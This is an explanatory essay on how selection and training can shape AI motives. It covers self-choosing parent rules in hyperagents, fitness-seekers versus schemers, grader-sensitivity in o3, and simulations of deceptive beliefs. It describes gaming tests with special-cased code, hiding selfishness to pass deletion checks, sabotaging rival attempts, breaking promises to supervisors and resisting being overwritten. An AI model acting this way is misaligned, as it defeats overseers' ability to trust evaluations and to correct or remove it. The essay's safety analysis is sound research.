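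A hyperagent's meta agent only writes the code of the next generation, so a better one does not directly raise the hyperagent's own score. Selection can favour a better meta agent only because the hyperagent's descendants score higher. To test whether this had happened, Zhang and colleagues moved parts of evolved hyperagents to the new task of grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and measured how much the best agent improved over 50 rounds.

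| Parts taken from evolved hyperagents | Median improvement in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Selection on task scores had therefore produced lineages with a general ability to improve other agents, although no score measured this ability directly. The researchers chose the hyperagents whose descendants had improved most, so a typical hyperagent might have done less well. Even so, a trait that benefits only later generations can apparently spread.

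In the main experiments, the hyperagents could not change how the system chose parents or evaluated agents. They also could not change the task data, the underlying language model or the number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues say they set these limits for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable.

### When agents chose the parents

The side experiment in *Hyperagents* let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, while the evaluation stayed fixed. The system initially chose parents at random. In each round, the newest agent's code picked the next parents, and the children could inherit or change that code. The researchers ran each version five times.

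| Rule for choosing parents | Median test score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Rewritten by the agents | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Written by the researchers and fixed | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

The differences were not statistically significant, so the ranking could be due to chance. In every run, the agents replaced the random choice within a few rounds. They wrote rules that balanced picking agents with high scores against trying those with few children, much like well-known search algorithms.

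This arrangement allows a lineage to spread without scoring well. If the newest agent's rule always picks the newest agent, that agent picks itself. Its child inherits the rule, becomes the newest agent and picks itself too. As long as the children keep the rule, no other lineage reproduces again, however well its members score. The protected member in the population of ten had to reach the top two before its trait could spread, but this lineage would take over immediately.

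It would probably also perform badly. In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested a version in which the newest agent was always the parent. Its median scores were 0.0 on the papers and 0.116 on the robot task, far below those of the full system.

They do not report a takeover of this kind. Some of the rules gave extra weight to recent agents, which would favour the newest agent, but this may have been only a way to keep the search moving. Five runs are also too few to rule out takeovers. A language model wrote the changes, probably to improve performance, so a self-choosing rule might appear less often than it would by random mutation.

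### Why gaming spreads more easily than self-interest

A trait can affect how many copies an agent leaves either through its score or in some other way. If $z$ is the amount of the trait, $s$ the score and $w$ the expected number of copies, then

$$\frac{dw}{dz} = \frac{\partial w}{\partial s}\,\frac{ds}{dz} + \frac{\partial w}{\partial z}.$$

The product is the effect through the score, and the last term covers every other effect on copying.

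Gaming raises the score by definition, so $ds/dz$ is positive. If higher scores lead to more copies, selection favours gaming whenever members can do it. The main exceptions are tricks that help rivals equally, as when the GenProg candidate deleted the answers, and rules that exclude the highest scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine's standard rule, for example, would make an agent that reached 90% by cheating a likely parent but exclude one that reached 100%.

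A drive to persist or acquire things has no such built-in connection to the score, and may raise it in one task and lower it in another. Apart from this effect on the score, selection favours the drive only if persisting or acquiring things itself produces copies.

That was true of processor time in Avida and of surviving the test in Ofria's experiment. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the archive already keeps every working agent, and using extra compute doesn't give an agent more children unless it improves the agent's score. An agent in this system can game its evaluation without any tendency to protect itself or gather resources.

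To limit gaming, designers can keep the scoring system out of the agents' reach and check results on tasks not used for selection. To avoid favouring self-preservation or acquisition for its own sake, they have to keep control of deletion, copying and the resources that copying requires. One lapse could undermine both sets of precautions, because PBT workers keep scores and saved weights in the same shared storage.

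## Agents that know how they are selected

Ofria's organisms held back during a test without knowing it was one, but a language model could understand that it is being tested. Its training data may include papers on reinforcement learning, PBT and benchmark scoring, which it can use to reason about its own situation.

An agent that knows how it is selected can influence its selection without the lucky mutation that Ofria's organisms needed, although this knowledge alone gives it no new ways to do so. It can also plan to behave differently once selection has stopped.

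### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioral selection model to predict which motives training will give an AI. In this model, training selects among cognitive patterns, which are recurring ways of thinking that lead to action. A single network can contain one pattern that checks what the tests require and another that does what the user asked.

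A causal graph shows what a pattern's actions can bring about. Reduced to a single chain, it runs:

cognitive pattern → action → result on the task → reward → influence in deployment → long-term consequences

A pattern has influence in deployment if it still drives behaviour when people use the finished model. It gains that influence by causing actions that earn a high reward, because gradient steps make those actions more likely, along with the thinking that led to them. In a PBT run, copying would provide another path to influence, because it spreads all the patterns in a high-scoring member's weights at once.

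Suppose a model thinks about the tests in 1% of its attempts at a programming task. It passes 90% of the time when it does and 60% when it doesn't. If training strengthens each pattern in proportion to its average reward, the odds that the model thinks about the tests grow by half each round. They start at 1 to 99 and pass even odds after 12 rounds. If the model learns to pass 90% of the time without thinking about the tests before then, the growth stops. A pattern that helps on many kinds of task has a further advantage, because training strengthens it on all of them.

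Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up from January 2026, describes three families of motive that can all produce the behaviour that training favours most.

| Family | What the AI aims at | Place in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Being selected, or something close to it such as reward | At influence in deployment, or just before it |
| Schemers | Something that influence makes possible, such as long-term power | After influence in deployment |
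| Kludges | A collection of narrower things, such as making tests pass and pleasing the user | Mostly well before influence in deployment |

### Three motives in one coding episode

Suppose a coding agent has to write a function that recognises leap years. The training program runs ten tests on the function and gives a reward of 1 if all of them pass. One test wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year.

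A fitness-seeker adds a special case for 1900 because it wants the reward. A schemer does the same because a good record will help it reach deployment, where it hopes to gain power. A kludge does it out of a habit of making code agree with tests. All three get a reward of 1, while an agent that cares only about giving the user a correct function doesn't add the special case and gets 0.

The score therefore wrongly ranks the honest programmer below the other three and does not distinguish among those three. Suppose a PBT population consisted of six kludges, three fitness-seekers and one schemer. If all ten always scored equally well and gradient steps did not change their motives, the mix of motives would drift at random. The schemer's lineage would have a one in ten chance of eventually filling the population, because it started with one of the ten slots.

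When selection does not distinguish between motives, other features of the motives or of the training process determine which one develops. *Fitness-Seekers* calls these features implicit priors and argues that they favour fitness-seekers over schemers. Both have a single goal that applies to every task, but a schemer must also reason that it should seek selection only while this serves its long-term goal. This extra reasoning never changes what the schemer does in training, so it may gradually disappear and leave a fitness-seeker. The argument is speculative, since unused reasoning might also persist because nothing acts against it.

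In a later LessWrong post, Anders and Alex compare reward-seekers that care only about the current episode with those that look beyond it. They think reinforcement learning makes the short-sighted kind more likely. But the far-sighted kind might come from earlier stages of training and survive if selection against it is weak, or adapt by protecting its goals from change.

The difference in motive matters most after training. On a job with no tests, a kludge may keep its old habits, while a fitness-seeker looks for whatever now comes closest to a score. A schemer may start to pursue power, which was already its goal during training.

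### What counts as being selected

Fitness-seekers could aim at several different things that usually go together. Redwood Research distinguishes an agent that wants reward on the current episode from one that wants a high return on each single action. The return on an action at step $t$ is the sum of the rewards that follow it,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, every action has the same return and the two agents behave alike. A third agent wants influence in deployment, and will give up reward to get it.

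In PBT, aiming for immediate reward and aiming to be copied can lead to different behaviour, because the score that decides copying need not match the reward used in the gradient steps. In the one-player game of Krueger and colleagues, an agent that understood the rules and aimed for immediate reward would always defect. One that aimed to be copied would not defect until the last step before copying. Copying would favour the second agent, although the gradient steps might train its aim away. Nobody has tested this with agents capable of such reasoning.

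*Fitness-Seekers* also mentions agents that want more reward than other attempts at the same task. Some common training methods for language models compare several attempts and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If an agent could sabotage the other attempts, training would favour the sabotage. This is the same kind of spite as the tagger's, but between attempts by a single model.

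*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, 2026) argues that fitness-seekers are less dangerous than schemers, partly because they want less. People could give an agent a high reward using few resources, whereas a schemer might want control of the world's resources. Fitness-seekers are also less likely to work together, since one running copy of a reward-seeker gains nothing from another's reward. Redwood Research still expects very capable fitness-seekers to be a serious danger, because taking control may become the surest way to secure even a modest goal.

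### What the model leaves out

Readers objected that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection, since an AI that thinks about its motives may change them, regardless of what its training favoured. The model's author agreed, and said that reflection might even be the dominant cause of AI motives.

According to *Fitness-Seekers*, fitness-seeking may be especially vulnerable to this. An agent that wants reward has no obvious way to act on that desire when it no longer has a grader or could control the grader completely. If the agent also has a weak long-term goal, that goal gives it a reason to shape its future motives, while wanting reward in the current episode does not.

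The author also accepted that selection in the ancestral environment leaves much of human motivation unexplained, because it comes from culture. He expects something similar in AIs once they are coherent enough. For example, one running copy of a model might take up an ambitious goal by chance and pass it to others through shared memory. As an example of a trait spreading this way, Redwood Research cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X. No designer sets a metric for ideas that spread like this, so the process is closer to selection in an ecosystem than to PBT.

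### Do language models think about their graders?

A model can earn high rewards without representing the grader, the process that scores its answers. To find out whether beliefs about graders affect behaviour, researchers have to change those beliefs and see whether the behaviour changes.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

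| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the earlier version keep its promise more often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than either percentage alone.

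The team repeated the comparison with harmless coding style preferences, such as whether the grader or the users preferred double quotes. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, o3 sided with the grader more as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described conflicting preferences of two parties other than the grader. In a separate experiment on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, training the model to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 percentage points to 86.

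Some models also mention graders without prompting. On evaluations aimed at this behaviour, the two o3 versions reasoned about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and acted on what it seemed to reward in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check.

These results are fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce sensitivity to the grader as a by-product, but they do not show why a model cares about the grader. Højmark and colleagues say their measure cannot distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal, which is roughly the difference between a fitness-seeker and a schemer. The o3 results also cover a single training run, so the trend did not require a population.

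### Does deception require selfishness?

An agent that understands how it is selected might hide traits that people select against. Boudry and Friederich consider this objection to their comparison with domestication. A breeder can remove a dog that bites, but an AI with a trace of selfishness might realise that people are looking for selfish AIs and pretend to be unselfish.

They reply that such an agent must already be selfish, which may make the argument circular. They call an AI selfish if its unconditional goals include its own continued existence, and perhaps its reproduction. An agent without such a goal has no selfishness to hide, so hiding cannot explain how selfishness first arose.

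They add that a properly Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations, each slightly more selfish than the one before, without provoking the designers to select against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect this.

The circularity reply is right that deception does not create the first selfish agent, but hiding can still affect whether that agent's lineage survives. Suppose one of ten PBT members is selfish, all ten play equally well, and the designer has added a check meant to delete selfish members. The selfish member's lineage ends if it always fails the check, but has a one in ten chance of filling the population if it hides its selfishness and always passes.

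The condition about designers is also easier to meet in PBT than in the AI industry. Developers discuss a new model before releasing it and may notice a problem. A PBT worker uses only scores, so a slow change that doesn't affect them would trigger no response during the run. The change would still need a consistent cause to build up steadily, because drift has no direction.

### Aims without a long ancestry

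The first selfish agent can arise without many generations of selection, because gradient learning can give a network a new aim within a single training run. Højmark and colleagues cite a well-known game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. It learned to run to the right, which worked in training but was not what its designers wanted. This behavior did not have to evolve gradually from ancestors that ran slightly to the right.

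*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) starts from the observation that reinforcement-learning agents often pursue unintended goals outside the situations they trained in. It examines more than 100 training sequences and tests the resulting behaviour in over 250 unfamiliar environments. The coin example shows only that an aim can appear without anyone choosing it and without gradual evolution. The aim in that example, running to the right, is not selfish.

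Language models have another possible source of aims. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a language model as learning to simulate many characters from its initial training on text, and later training as bringing out and refining one of them, the Assistant. Human writing contains many characters who cling to life and power, so a model may be able to play a selfish character before any developer selects among models. That selfishness would still have come from evolution, but from the evolution of the humans who wrote the text.

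Boudry and Friederich can accept all of this. They do not rule out catastrophes from AI deception, but they say that if selfishness did not build up gradually, natural selection was not responsible. They add that this would be small consolation. In PBT, responsibility would be harder to assign, because gradient steps could produce the aim in one member and copying could then spread it to all the others.

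### A simulation of imperfect tests

Repeated testing can also spread a harmful trait that no agent planned. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) modelled populations of AIs that have no intentions, each holding a fixed number of "beliefs". A belief has an alignment signal $a$, which affects test results, and a true value $v$, which does not. It counts as deceptive if $a$ is positive and $v$ is negative, meaning that it looks good on the test but does harm.

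An AI's test result $F$ is a weighted average of the signals of the beliefs that the questions activate. The AI becomes a parent with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta F_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta F_j}},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of selection. This is the smooth copying rule that Borghi and colleagues used for PBT, with an adjustable strength.

In the simplest version, children are exact copies of their parents, and signal and value have a correlation of $\rho$ across beliefs. Before selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is $\frac14 - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$, which is 25% if signal and value are unrelated and about 10% if $\rho = 0.8$. After selection, the share averaged 34.7% over 50 runs when signal and value were unrelated. With a perfect correlation, the share was zero because no belief could look good but do harm.

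Eicher then drew the beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs tended to have a high signal and a high value, neutral ones were low on both, and deceptive ones combined a high signal with a negative value. Deceptive beliefs ended up as 31.8% of the total when 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, and 55.3% when half did.

The initial figure of 10% and the final figure of 31.8% measure different things. The final figure counts every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, including some from the other clusters. If the clusters were as spread out as the beliefs in the simplest version, and signal and value were uncorrelated within each cluster, between 22% and 30% of all beliefs would have counted as deceptive before any selection. Under these assumptions, testing made deceptive beliefs more common but did not triple their share.

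Random mutation let selection raise test results further. Under strong selection, the average rose from 0.698 without mutation to 0.962 with it. But the AIs did not become any more beneficial. Among the populations with mutation, true value was slightly lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058).

Eicher also tried to improve the testing:

- Rewriting the questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and lowered true value by 0.060.
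- Evaluators who gradually got better at recognising true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but test results fell.
- Combining both changes with mutation reduced the share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.122, with no significant change in test results.

The simulation partly answers Boudry and Friederich. It illustrates how a hidden trait can become fixed in a population by chance, or through its connection with something the test rewards, even if no agent is trying to hide it. But the pool contains deceptive beliefs from the start, and mutation only draws from the same pool, so the simulation assumes the traits whose origin is in dispute. Harmful beliefs are also not necessarily selfish. Finally, the simulation treats beliefs as independent and adds up their effects, but there is no reason to expect real networks to work this way.

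### Survival as a means

An agent may also seek survival without valuing it. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that, unless people deliberately build them otherwise, AIs "will have a strong drive toward self-preservation". The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same means, such as survival and resources. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it places no value on its own existence.

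Boudry and Friederich treat this argument as outside the scope of their paper because it does not depend on natural selection. The robot's reason to stay switched on comes from its goal and its understanding of the world, whether a breeder, an engineer or a gradient step gave it that goal. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* makes a similar argument that future AIs that are good at planning might develop long-term goals that people do not want, and then seek power to achieve them.

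How this applies to PBT depends on what the agent wants. An agent that wants to collect apples in the current episode has no reason to care whether a worker overwrites it afterwards. Suppose instead that two members both want as many apples as possible to be collected over the whole run, by anyone. One collects 40 per episode and the other 60. If a worker copies the better member over the worse one, their total rises from 100 to about 120 per episode, so the worse member's own goal gives it a reason to welcome being overwritten.

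If the rival wants pears instead, overwriting would leave nobody to collect apples, so an agent that only wants the apples collected would have a reason to protect its weights. An agent that wants to collect the apples itself would have that reason whichever fruit the rival wants. Members of a PBT population often descend from the same founder and train on the same task, so they may well share a goal, and the instrumental reason to resist overwriting would then be weak. An agent with either of these goals would still have an instrumental reason to gather resources such as compute if they would help to collect more apples.

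The argument about designer-run selection can therefore show only that copying by score gives no special reward to wanting survival or compute for their own sake. A capable planner may still want them as means to other goals.

Copying affects what such a planner can do without being overwritten. A member that spends half of each episode guarding its weights collects fewer apples, so a worker will probably overwrite it unless the guarding succeeds. A member that understands why its survival would be useful, but has had no chance to act on this, scores the same as before. If the task rewards long-range planning, copying will also spread the planning ability that such reasoning requires.
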